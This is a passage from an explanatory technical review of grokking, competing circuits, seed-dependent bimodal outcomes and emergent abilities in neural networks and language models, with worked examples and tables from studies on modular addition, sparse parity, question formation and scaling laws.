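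The delay between training and test accuracy rising was shorter when the network trained on a larger share of the table. When the network learned to combine permutations of five objects from 25% to 30% of the table, cutting the training data by 1% raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. On a few operations, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, the network did not generalise in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

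### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a one-layer transformer had learned after grokking addition modulo 113. It had trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its method treats each number as an angle, so that adding two numbers means adding two rotations. For a frequency $w = 2\pi k/P$, where $k$ is a whole number, the steps are:

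1. The network converts $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $wa$ and $wb$.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine them, using the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

3. The output layer gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

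A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, so $c = a + b \bmod P$ gets the highest score.

For example, 3 + 5 equals 1 with modulus 7. With $k = 1$, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°, so 3 becomes 154.3° and 5 becomes 257.1°. Their cosines are −0.90 and −0.22, and their sines are 0.43 and −0.97. The first identity gives $(-0.90)(-0.22) - (0.43)(-0.97) \approx 0.62$, which is the cosine of 51.4°, the angle for 1. The table shows the score for each possible answer, first with this frequency alone and then with the scores for $k = 2$ added.

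| Answer $c$ | Score with $k = 1$ | Score with $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −1.12 |

The second frequency widens the gap between the correct answer and the runners-up from 0.38 to 1.60. Widening the gap matters more for a larger modulus. With modulus 113 and one frequency, the runners-up would score 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies.

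They tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed the five frequencies from the output layer's input, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

This is a general algorithm for the whole table, including the 70% of pairs that the network never saw in training. It does not extend to 150 + 20, because the network has no symbol for 150. (Researchers have since reported that some large language models use trigonometry to add, too.)

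### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change steadily before performance changes suddenly.

Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the network's output. It falls as the algorithm becomes able to do the task by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples with those five frequencies removed. A network that relies on memorised answers barely uses the five frequencies, so its excluded loss is low. If the excluded loss rises while the ordinary training loss stays low, the network has begun to use the algorithm even on examples it had memorised.

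These measures divide training into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | still high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, training loss and test loss both stay flat even though the network is changing internally. This is probably because the network's output combines the algorithm's scores with those from the memorised answers. On pairs the network has not seen, the memorising components add errors that outweigh the correct answer. Test performance jumps when the network loses these components.

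The network formed a general algorithm gradually over thousands of epochs, and test performance jumped only during cleanup. Neither explanation of emergence, as people usually state it, fits this result. The network did acquire a new computation, as the mechanism explanation holds, but the jump doesn't mark when this happened. The measurement explanation is right that steady progress lay behind the sudden change in the score, but finding that progress required knowing the algorithm, and switching to a continuous score such as test loss would not have revealed it.

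Cleanup was fairly abrupt. The sum of the squared weights, which had been declining smoothly, dropped sharply, and the restricted loss curve bent at about the same time. The rapid change was mostly the removal of the old solution.

Modular addition is also a clear case of consolidation, since one algorithm replaced thousands of memorised answers after coexisting with them for some 8,000 epochs. If training had stopped at epoch 9,000, the network would have contained most of a general algorithm and still failed the test.

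Both progress measures depend on hindsight. Barez and colleagues note that researchers normally derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues had to know the five final frequencies before they could look for them in earlier checkpoints, and they acknowledge that their measures can't predict when accuracy will jump.

### Hidden progress without memorisation

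Progress can be hidden even when a network cannot memorise answers. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on sparse parity, a single-output version of the odd-or-even task that Baherwani and colleagues used. The network has to discover which few of its random input bits determine the answer. In the main experiments, each training step used fresh random strings, so there was no fixed training set to memorise. With nearly all of the designs, the error still stayed flat for a long time and then fell rapidly.

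Two findings by Barak and colleagues count against the idea that the network tried combinations at random until it found the right one. Only three of the 30 bits count, which gives 4,060 possible sets. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any particular later one, so some runs should succeed early, but none did in a million runs. How long a run took also depended mainly on its initial weights and much less on the random examples it received.

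They argue instead that each step of gradient descent contains a faint signal about which bits count. In a small example, write five bits as +1 or −1 and let the correct output be the product of the first two. Start with one artificial neuron that adds up all five bits and outputs the total if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. Under the simple loss that Barak and colleagues use for this kind of example, averaging over all 32 inputs gives a first change of

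$$+0.1875\,\eta \ \text{ for each relevant bit}, \qquad -0.0625\,\eta \ \text{ for each irrelevant bit},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. One neuron of this kind can't compute the product, but after a single step its weights already distinguish the two bits that count. The signal gets weaker as the number of bits grows, so a larger network of neurons needs many steps to amplify it.

To follow this amplification, Barak and colleagues measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values. This distance grew gradually while the loss was flat, and it differed between networks learning a parity and networks trained on noise. They also proved that, in a simplified design, the network spends almost all of its training with an error of at least 49%, then quickly reaches perfect accuracy. The cause is similar to that in induction heads, where each sub-circuit gains little until the others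 have grown.

Limiting the number of training examples and reusing them produced grokking on the same task. The delay can therefore have two sources, since the rule may take a long time to find and memorised answers may then interfere with it.

### Why the general circuit takes over

It isn't obvious why a network keeps learning after it gets every training example right. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute this to weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In Nanda and colleagues' runs, weight decay alone would halve a weight in about 700 steps. Weight decay favors circuits that produce the same correct answers with smaller weights, which Varma and colleagues call more efficient.

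A memorising circuit has to store something for every training example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows. The general circuit needs the same weights however many examples there are. Suppose that memorising needs one unit of weight per example, and the general circuit needs 3,000 units in total. Memorising then needs less weight than the general circuit below 3,000 examples and more above it. At this critical dataset size, the two are equally efficient. Grokking occurs above this size if the network learns to memorise quickly and develops the general circuit slowly.

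Varma and colleagues used this account to predict two effects that they then observed. In ungrokking, a network that has already generalised goes back to memorising when it continues to train on a set smaller than the critical size, and its test accuracy collapses. In semi-grokking, a network trained on a set near the critical size ends up with partial test accuracy. They also correctly predicted that the strength of weight decay would not affect the final accuracy after ungrokking, because weight decay penalises both circuits in the same way.

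Ungrokking limits general claims about consolidation because it shows that more training does not always lead a network to a general algorithm. The network replaced the correct algorithm it had learned with memorisation because memorising had become more efficient. The outcome depends on how much data the network has to fit.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found a similar competition on sparse parity. Before the jump, a dense subnetwork of many neurons determined the predictions and generalised poorly. Afterwards, a sparse subnetwork determined them. The weights of its few neurons had grown rapidly while the other neurons' weights slowly shrank. This sparse subnetwork seems to have grown faster than the modular addition circuit did, although the two studies measured different things.

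Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because a network trained by Power and colleagues generalised without it, after nearly a million steps. They found that adding weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most other changes they tried. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. However, Nanda and colleagues cite work by Thilak and colleagues suggesting that an instability in the training method can have a similar effect without explicit regularisation.

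A delay also does not prove that a circuit has formed. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace grokking to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs and has no layers in which a circuit could form. The shape of the accuracy curve would therefore not have been enough to show that a network had learned a new algorithm for modular addition. The evidence for that comes from examining the network's internal workings.

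### Competition between circuits as models grow

Most of these experiments vary the length of training, whereas the 2022 claim about emergent abilities concerned model size. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the idea of competing circuits to models of different sizes in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and varied their width, the number of values used to represent each token. Wider networks could memorise more examples and needed fewer to generalise. About 3,000 training pairs were enough for near-perfect test accuracy at a width of 64, while a width of 32 required about 4,000.

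With only 2,600 training pairs, test accuracy first improved as networks grew, then fell to zero for widths between 24 and 40, then improved again. With 4,000 pairs or more, the dip disappeared. Huang and colleagues attribute the dip to memorisation. The smallest networks can't memorise the whole training set, so they can reduce their loss further only by learning some of the rule. Medium-sized networks can memorise everything and do. In still wider networks, the general circuit becomes the more efficient option again.

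Huang and colleagues then made modular addition look like an emergent ability. They trained the network on 3,000 addition pairs and 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction problems with random answers, which it could only memorise. Test accuracy on addition stayed near zero until the network was about 1,570 times as large as one that could learn addition alone. They suggest that smaller networks used up their capacity on memorising, and that language models may develop general skills late for the same reason, since these models also have to store many facts.

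If memorising uses up capacity, doubling the number of random answers should increase the model size at which addition appears. Huang and colleagues report that it made little difference, which is a weakness in the explanation, although the sizes they tested may have been too far apart to show the effect. Separating the parameters for the two tasks did make addition appear in smaller networks, which supports the idea that the tasks compete, though not necessarily for storage.

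Huang and colleagues also inferred the circuits from test accuracy and did not look for them inside the networks. They reported only the best of three runs at each size, so their results don't show how often a network of that size fails. The larger networks had up to eight layers instead of one, so depth changed along with the number of parameters. Random answers are an extreme case, because facts about the world have patterns that a network can use to store them using less capacity. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cover only algorithmic tasks.

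### Looking for grokking in pre-training

Grokking is hard to define in language models because pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, usually makes about one pass through the data. The model therefore has no small, fixed set of examples to master first and generalise from later. Researchers who look for grokking in pre-training have to decide what counts as memorised and what counts as new, and they disagree on how to do so.

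Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied 10 checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. The researchers took 10,000 samples of training text in each of four areas (mathematics, code, commonsense and chemistry) and counted a sample as memorised once its training loss became low and stayed low. They then measured generalisation by fine-tuning each checkpoint to follow instructions and testing it on benchmarks.

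Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after the loss on many training samples had levelled off. Li and colleagues matched groups of training samples with similar benchmark questions and found this delay in every pair, though at a different time in each. They call this local grokking. The delay was longer for groups whose samples were memorised later.

Li and colleagues' memorised samples may not have been memorised. They point out that, with so little repetition, the loss on a passage can become low before the model has trained on it, and they concede that earlier work might have called this generalisation. The jumps in the matched groups also result partly from how the benchmark questions were sorted. Li and colleagues grouped them by the checkpoint from which the model's answers stayed correct, so accuracy on each group has to reach 100% at that checkpoint, whatever happens inside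 the model.

Li and colleagues also tracked which experts processed each sample. After the training loss on a group of samples levelled off, the sequences of experts used for different samples became more alike, and the selection of experts became more consistent from one layer to the next. Both measures correlated with benchmark accuracy at between 0.92 and 0.99 in absolute value, much more consistently than training loss did. This would fit a shift from separate solutions to shared ones. But the correlations come from at most 10 checkpoints of a single training run, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated.

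Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticise this design because it has no held-out examples and because fine-tuning the checkpoints makes it unclear whether pre-training alone produced the pattern. They trained their own models, with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters, on about 200 million tokens of web text, then tested them, without fine-tuning, on BLiMP's pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For each pair, they identified the shortest phrase that contains the grammatical contrast. They counted the pair as exposed if either version of the phrase occurred word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise.

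On five grammatical phenomena, the models reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs earlier than on unexposed ones. To check that this wasn't chance, Muckatira and colleagues randomly divided the pairs into groups of the same sizes 1,000 times. For each phenomenon, the real delay was significantly longer than the delays between random groups in at least two of the three training runs. The researchers began with six suitable phenomena and dropped one that showed no delay.

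This is a better comparison, though the delay may have a simpler cause. Phrases that occur word for word in the training text probably contain more common words than phrases that don't, and a model learns common words sooner. Randomly dividing the pairs can't rule this out. Muckatira and colleagues cite a finding that word frequency has only a small effect on grammar tests, but that finding comes from fully trained models, and their own models were at an early stage of training. They also counted a pair as exposed if its phrase appeared at any point in training, even if it first appeared after the model had learned to get that pair right.

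They also found that the difference between the models' internal representations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences became a better predictor of which sentence was grammatical, and that attention to the word that determines the correct form was concentrated in a few heads. Their attention analysis compares step 100 with a checkpoint after accuracy on the unexposed pairs had reached 80%. A model learns a great deal about language between those points, so the comparison can't show that these heads caused the delayed improvement.

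Neither study found the pattern that Power and colleagues described, in which a network gets almost all of its training examples right but stays near chance on other examples for a long time. Both groups mention work by Lv and colleagues, who argue that a 162-million-parameter model learned to copy from context in a grokking-like way as induction heads formed. This is the closest link to a known circuit, but it involves a simple skill in a small model.

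### Differences between these tasks and language-model training

The modular addition task has only 12,769 possible questions, each with one correct answer, and a single algorithm solves them all. Nobody could write out a complete table of questions and answers for a skill such as summarising an article, or be sure that one algorithm covers it. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use more circuits to do much harder tasks, and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

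The modular addition network also passed through its training set 40,000 times, so it could memorise every answer and still have thousands of passes left to replace memorisation with a general algorithm. A language model has much less opportunity to do either because it sees most passages about once, although common facts and phrases recur in different documents. These experiments also used strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the memorising components after the training loss has little effect on the weights. Language models usually train with weaker weight decay.

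The circuit-efficiency account implies that the long delay should be rare when data are plentiful, because memorising is then inefficient from the start. In modular addition, the gap between training and test performance disappeared when Nanda and colleagues gave the network enough data, though both losses still fell sharply after a number of epochs, much as they do for sparse parity with fresh examples. If large language models learn general algorithms in this way, their performance on training and test examples should improve suddenly and together, without a long period of memorisation beforehand. The bump in the training loss when induction heads form looks more like this than like grokking.

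## Repeated training runs that learn either the rule or the shortcut

In modular addition, the amount of training data affects whether a network learns a general algorithm or memorises answers. Training runs that differ only in their random seeds can also produce different results, with one network learning a rule and another relying on a shortcut.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, argue that this accounts for many apparent jumps in ability. They published an expanded version in 2026 as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained up to 250 networks at each model size, rather than the usual one. On some tasks the scores were bimodal, with failed runs clustered around one value and successful runs around another. As models grow, the share of successful runs can rise gradually even though each run lands in one cluster or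 the other.

### A gradual change that looks like a jump

Suppose a successful run scores 80% on some task, a failed run scores 0%, and success becomes more common over four model sizes.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Most common score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| Second | 45% | 0% | 36% |
| Third | 55% | 80% | 44% |
| Largest | 80% | 80% | 64% |

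The most common score jumps from 0% to 80% between the second and third model sizes, but the chance of success rises by only ten percentage points, and the average score does not jump.

Suppose a researcher trains one model of each size. There is a 51% chance that the models fail up to some size and succeed at every larger size, and anyone who saw a chart of these results would probably conclude that the ability emerges at a threshold. Another researcher who repeated the work might find a different threshold, because the jump is about equally likely to come at the second, third or fourth size. There is also a 41% chance that the score falls at some point as models get larger. In the remaining 8% of cases, all four models succeed or all four fail.

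A survey of emergent abilities like the one by Wei and colleagues would include charts with a clean jump and leave out those with a dip, which would make jumps look more regular than they are. If luck explains a published jump, repeating the training runs should sometimes move the jump or produce a larger model that fails.

### Counting and adding past the training length

Zhao and colleagues tested this idea on two tasks that require length generalisation (handling longer problems than any in the training data). They trained two series of small transformers from scratch, one with increasing numbers of layers and the other with increasingly wide layers.

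In the counting task, the model receives two numbers and has to count from one to the other. Given 5 and 9, it should write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. The training sequences had up to 30 numbers, and the main test used sequences of 60. Zhao and colleagues did 250 training runs for each model size.

For addition, they trained 200 runs of each size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. The model writes the answer from right to left, so it can work out each carry before writing the digit that depends on it. The researchers also give digits with the same place value the same label. In 34 + 28, the 3 and the 2 share one label, and the 4 and the 8 share another. The model writes 2 with the units label and then 6 with the tens label, which makes 62. Earlier work had found that transformers with these two aids can add longer numbers than they were trained on, but that the results vary a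 great deal between seeds.

On both tasks, exact-match scores at many model sizes formed a high cluster and a low cluster. For addition, the most common score rose sharply at a certain size, while the average over all runs rose more smoothly. Zhao and colleagues then looked separately at the runs that scored above 20%. The share of these runs and their average score both rose gradually, with one exception between two and three layers.

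To show how much a single-run chart depends on luck, they drew 250 curves for the counting task, each using the same seed number at every model size. A seed number produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, so each curve amounts to one random draw per size. They ranked the curves by two measures from BIG-Bench. If $y_i$ is the score at the $i$-th size and $I$ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores (negative if the highest comes first), then

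$$\text{breakthroughness} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{median}\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}, \qquad \text{linearity} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{mean}\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}.$$

A curve with scores of 2%, 3%, 5%, 85% and 88% has a breakthroughness of about 34 and a linearity of 2.1. A curve that climbs from 2% to 88% in four equal steps scores 4 on both measures. With seed 93, counting looked like a classic emergent ability, and with seed 205 it improved steadily. The curves for these two seeds were the most extreme of 250, so they show how much the random seed can change a curve but not how often it makes such a large difference.

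### Minimum capacity

The bimodal pattern appeared suddenly as the models grew. In the smallest addition models, every run failed on the longer sums. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers in one series and at two attention heads per layer in the other. Most runs still failed at these sizes, and the most common score jumped only in larger models.

Zhao and colleagues measured this change with the Wasserstein distance, which compares two whole sets of scores. With equal numbers of runs, one can sort both sets from worst to best, pair them off, and take the square root of the average squared difference:

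$$W_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_{(i)} - y_{(i)}\right)^2}.$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest score at one model size and $y_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest at the largest size. This distance fell sharply when the first successful runs appeared and then shrank more gradually. The researchers conclude that a model needs at least three layers, or two heads, to learn the task at all. Counting also has a minimum capacity, since every one-layer model they trained counted almost perfectly up to the training length but failed at twice that length.

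This result supports the mechanism explanation, because a model below the minimum size cannot learn the task, however lucky the training run. But the threshold may be less clean than it looks. Layers can only be added whole, so going from two to three is a large step in size. And if the true success rate at some size were 1%, 200 runs would all fail about 13% of the time, so a small number of runs can miss rare successes, just as a small test can miss rare correct answers.

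A failed run might also have succeeded with more training, as in grokking. Zhao and colleagues trained each model until it mastered problems of the lengths it was trained on, or until it reached a limit of 10,000 steps for counting and 30,000 for addition. The share of successful runs is therefore a result for a particular model size and training budget.

### When wider networks fail more often

On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues kept the depth at four layers and widened the network. The average score rose, fell over a range of intermediate widths, and rose again. Scores on some natural-language tasks show a similar dip as models grow.

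If $P$ is the chance of success, $S$ the average score of successful runs and $F$ that of failed runs, the overall average is

$$PS + (1-P)F.$$

Suppose $F$ is 0. If $P$ falls from 60% to 30% while $S$ improves from 80% to 90%, the average drops from 48% to 27%. Something like this happened in the counting task. As the networks widened, fewer runs scored above 50%, but the scores of those that did kept improving. Making the networks deeper did not cause a dip.

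Zhao and colleagues suggest that different solutions compete during training. They don't identify the one that wins in the wider networks, but it works perfectly well for sequences of the training length. So in this task, as networks got wider, they were for a while less likely to learn the method that extends to longer sequences.

### The worst token in the answer

Exact-match scoring could have produced the two clusters by itself. Suppose the runs' accuracy on each number were spread evenly from 90% to 100%. A run with 95% accuracy would get a 60-number answer entirely right only about 5% of the time, so at least half of the runs would score near zero.

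Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the runs with a continuous measure. For an answer whose correct tokens have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_L$, the error is the largest per-token loss:

$$\text{error} = \max_{t}\,(-\log p_t) = -\log\left(\min_t p_t\right).$$

If a model gives nine of ten correct tokens a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.2, the error is 1.61, which is the loss on the weakest token. Raising that token's probability to 0.95 reduces the error to 0.05. This measure follows exact match closely, since one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, but it has no cutoff. When the error is below 0.69, every correct token has a probability above one half and is therefore the model's top choice.

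The runs still formed two clusters under this score. They also formed two clusters in the 2025 version of the paper, which used the smallest probability itself. The loss is the better test, because a chart of probabilities can place very different failures in one cluster at zero.

The score is continuous, but it depends entirely on the lowest-scoring token, so it can't show whether a failed run is bad at the whole task or goes wrong at only one position.

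### Relearning to answer multiple-choice questions

Training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated repeated runs using the trained 0.5-billion-parameter model from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. For each run, they replaced the model's last attention layer and its output layer with a new set of random weights, then trained the whole network on a mixture of news text and practice questions for MMLU.

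In the 2025 version, which had 20 runs per mixture, most models scored close to 0% on MMLU when practice questions made up 5% of the training data. With 10% practice questions, the runs split into two groups: some failed to produce valid answers, and the others scored 25% or more. With more than 20% practice questions, every run did better than guessing. The 2026 version used 80 runs per mixture, and the scores still split in the mixture with 10% practice questions. They also split when Zhao and colleagues scored the models by log-likelihood, a continuous score based on the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the answer.

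Models can score near 0% here because they have to write out an answer. The main difference between the clusters is therefore whether a model has learned to reply with one of the options, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures to the answer format. Log-likelihood doesn't separate format from knowledge either, because it improves once a model learns to answer with a letter, even if the model is only guessing. This experiment doesn't explain the bend that Du and colleagues tied to a loss threshold, because that bend starts at 25%, not near 0%.

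A larger Qwen2.5 model (1.5 billion parameters) beat guessing in every run at the 10% mixture. To find where it failed, Zhao and colleagues had to reduce the share of practice questions to between 0.01% and 0.5%. They used only 20 runs per mixture for this model, and its scores rose gradually without a clear split. Some runs gave valid answers to only some questions. The researchers suspect that a few examples were enough to bring out an ability the larger model already had. If so, the bimodal pattern depends on model size and is not a general feature of learning this task.

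Another limit is that the experiment compares how runs relearned a lost skill, which may not resemble how a model acquires it in pre-training. The researchers removed the last layers of a trained model, and all the runs started with the same trained weights in the remaining layers, including any knowledge of the exam subjects stored there. The 0.5-billion-parameter model had scored 39.5% on MMLU before the removal, and further training on the researchers' mixtures did not fully restore that score.

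Answer formats can also vary by chance in much larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model that researchers fine-tuned three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. In one run, the model left out the requested answer line 10% of the time and averaged 76.2% on the tests. In another, it left the line out 41% of the time and averaged 68.7%. The difference between seeds was larger than the effect of any change the researchers made to the data or the training recipe. Three runs are too few to show whether the results form clusters, but the difference between them shows that relying on a single run can be misleading.

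### A grammatical rule against a shortcut

Failed runs in the counting task may have used any of several methods. In the 2026 version, Zhao and colleagues added question formation, a task for which researchers know in advance both the rule a model should learn and the shortcut it might learn instead.

The model turns a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Both the linear shortcut, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and the hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause, give this answer. The hierarchical rule is the correct one in English.

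The rule and the shortcut turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into different questions. The shortcut produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The training questions use only sentences on which both methods agree, and the test uses sentences on which they disagree. A model that always follows the rule scores 100% on this test, and one that always follows the shortcut scores 0%, although both are perfect on questions like those in training.

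Zhao and colleagues trained each model size 80 times. Some six-layer runs learned the hierarchical rule and others learned the linear shortcut. The three-layer runs did not split this way and scored near 70%.

These runs give direct evidence about heuristics and general algorithms, because a model succeeds only if it learns a general rule instead of a heuristic that fits the training questions equally well. A larger model can still learn the heuristic, and a six-layer model that does so scores far below a typical three-layer model on the same test. In this comparison, extra depth made the runs more consistent in following one method, but that method was not always the general rule.

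### How training data change the odds

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, had already studied why runs on this task end so differently. They trained 50 six-layer transformers on each of several datasets. Every run got 100% on questions like those in training, so this score did not show which method a run had learned.

Whether a model learned the rule or the shortcut depended on a second task in the training data, in which the model repeats a statement unchanged. Some of these statements contained a clause inside the main clause, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." Linguists call this centre embedding. To predict "does" in such a sentence, the model has to connect it with "unicorn" across a clause of varying length, and a rule based on the nearest words handles this badly. In other statements, the extra clause came at the end, where it doesn't separate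 the subject from its verb.

None of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule for questions when the statements to be copied included no centre embedding, but most did when all the statements had it. Replacing as little as 1% of these statements with ones whose extra clause came at the end made runs noticeably less likely to learn the rule. No training question required the rule, so the models must have carried something over from the copying task.

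Qin and colleagues also tested each run every 2,000 steps and measured how much its accuracy moved between tests:

$$\text{total variation} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left|\text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1}\right|.$$

Here $T$ is the set of tests. Over 300,000 steps, the total variation is about 0.007 for a run that climbs once from 0% to 100%, and 0.6 for a run that alternates between 20% and 80% at every test.

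The stable runs all finished at 0% or 100% accuracy. The others swung between the rule and the shortcut, sometimes until the end of training, and their final accuracy lay anywhere in between. The results became clearly bimodal only after Qin and colleagues excluded these runs. If a run is still swinging, its final score depends partly on when the researcher stops training, so a count of successes and failures can make the outcome look more settled than it is.

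On the original version of the dataset, every run's accuracy on the test sentences first fell to 0%, which means that the model had adopted the shortcut. Some runs later moved to the rule, well after their training loss had levelled off. This is similar to grokking, except that the network replaces a working heuristic rather than memorised answers. Often the change did not last, and accuracy fell back by a large amount. Qin and colleagues attribute the delay to competition between the parts of the data that favour each method. When the data favoured only one method, the models learned it directly.

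More varied training data also pushed the models towards a general method, though not always the right one. In one experiment, all the copied statements had centre embedding, but the number of sentence structures varied. With fewer than five structures, the models memorised. They applied the rule to structures they had seen in training, but chose at random, with about 25% accuracy, on very different ones. With 5 to 20 structures, many runs were unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the rule. When the data favoured the shortcut, greater variety made the models commit to the shortcut.

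A second task gave similar results. The model had to change a past-tense verb to the present, choosing between "the keys to the cabinet are here", where the verb agrees with its subject, and "the keys to the cabinet is here", where it agrees with the nearest noun. Most runs failed on centre-embedded sentences when these made up 5% of the data, but got them right when the share rose to 50%.

### What the clusters mean for the two explanations

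Zhao and colleagues show that a chart with one run per size can make a gradual change look sudden, even with a continuous score. This gives the measurement explanation a second source of false jumps, besides the scoring rule. In the illustration above, training more runs at each size would remove the jump, but partial credit would not, because no run is halfway between failure and success.

The clusters themselves better support the mechanism explanation. Successful and failed runs of the same size differ sharply under a continuous score, and in question formation they follow different rules. Addition also requires a minimum model capacity, which is close to the 2022 claim because smaller models lack an ability that larger ones can have. But Zhao and colleagues reject the idea that every model above the threshold will have it. The summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* for general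 readers warns against using a single model to judge what models of a given size can do.

Zhao and colleagues infer the two kinds of solution from scores and do not look for the corresponding circuits. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, cite other studies that link clusters of this kind to different internal mechanisms and to separate loss basins, regions of low loss in the space of possible weights. They also warn that averaging over seeds treats differences between runs as noise. In question formation, for example, the average could be 50% even if no model scores near 50%.

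This research comes from a small group of people. *Sometimes I am a Tree* has three authors, all of whom also worked on the paper by Zhao and colleagues, and Naomi Saphra is an author of all three papers. The closest to an independent replication is *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, which studied copying in Pythia using complete pre-training runs. Larger models learned to copy more reliably, which is consistent with the chance of success rising with size. But with only ten runs per size, an observed success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, which is too large to show whether the rise is gradual.

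Some skills depend less on luck. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena in 96 configurations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst seeds differed by 0.02 in the median case and by less than 0.16 in nine cases out of ten. The scale compresses differences between scores near chance, and three runs can easily miss a less common outcome. If one run in five learned a shortcut, all three runs would avoid it about half the time. Still, these results suggest that large differences between seeds are uncommon in ordinary grammar learning. Accuracy also tended to be lower on the phenomena where seeds differed more, as expected if luck matters most for skills that a model can only just learn.

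Zhao and colleagues' evidence comes from small transformers trained on artificial tasks and from language models in which they retrained two parts. They call for tests of whether scores on emergent benchmarks are also bimodal across full language models pre-trained from scratch with different seeds. Developers rarely repeat a training run for the largest models, so nobody knows how often a second run of the same size would learn a different method.

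## The smooth loss curve as a sum of many small steps

Averaging over training runs can hide the fact that each run either learns a rule or fails to. The loss curves behind scaling laws are averages over a very large number of tokens, so they might also hide sudden changes. Many small, sudden improvements at different times can add up to a smooth curve. A smooth loss therefore does not mean that the network is changing smoothly inside, which matters for the measurement explanation because it starts from a loss that falls smoothly as models grow.

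Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory of why scaling laws exist. They assume that predicting text requires many separate units of knowledge, which they call quanta. Each might be a fact, an algorithm or another basic skill, and a network has either learned it or not. They also assume that a well-trained network learns the most frequently useful quanta first, and that when quanta are ranked by how often they are useful, this frequency falls as a power law.

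### From single steps to a power law

Suppose that each prediction needs only one unit, and that the share of predictions needing the $k$-th unit is proportional to $1/k^2$. Until the network learns a unit, its loss stays high on the predictions that need it. After it has learned the first $n$ units, the loss it could still remove is therefore proportional to

$$\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k^2} \approx \frac{1}{n}.$$

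| Units learned, $n$ | Sum of $1/k^2$ beyond $n$ | $1/n$ | Share of the remaining loss that the next unit removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.100 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

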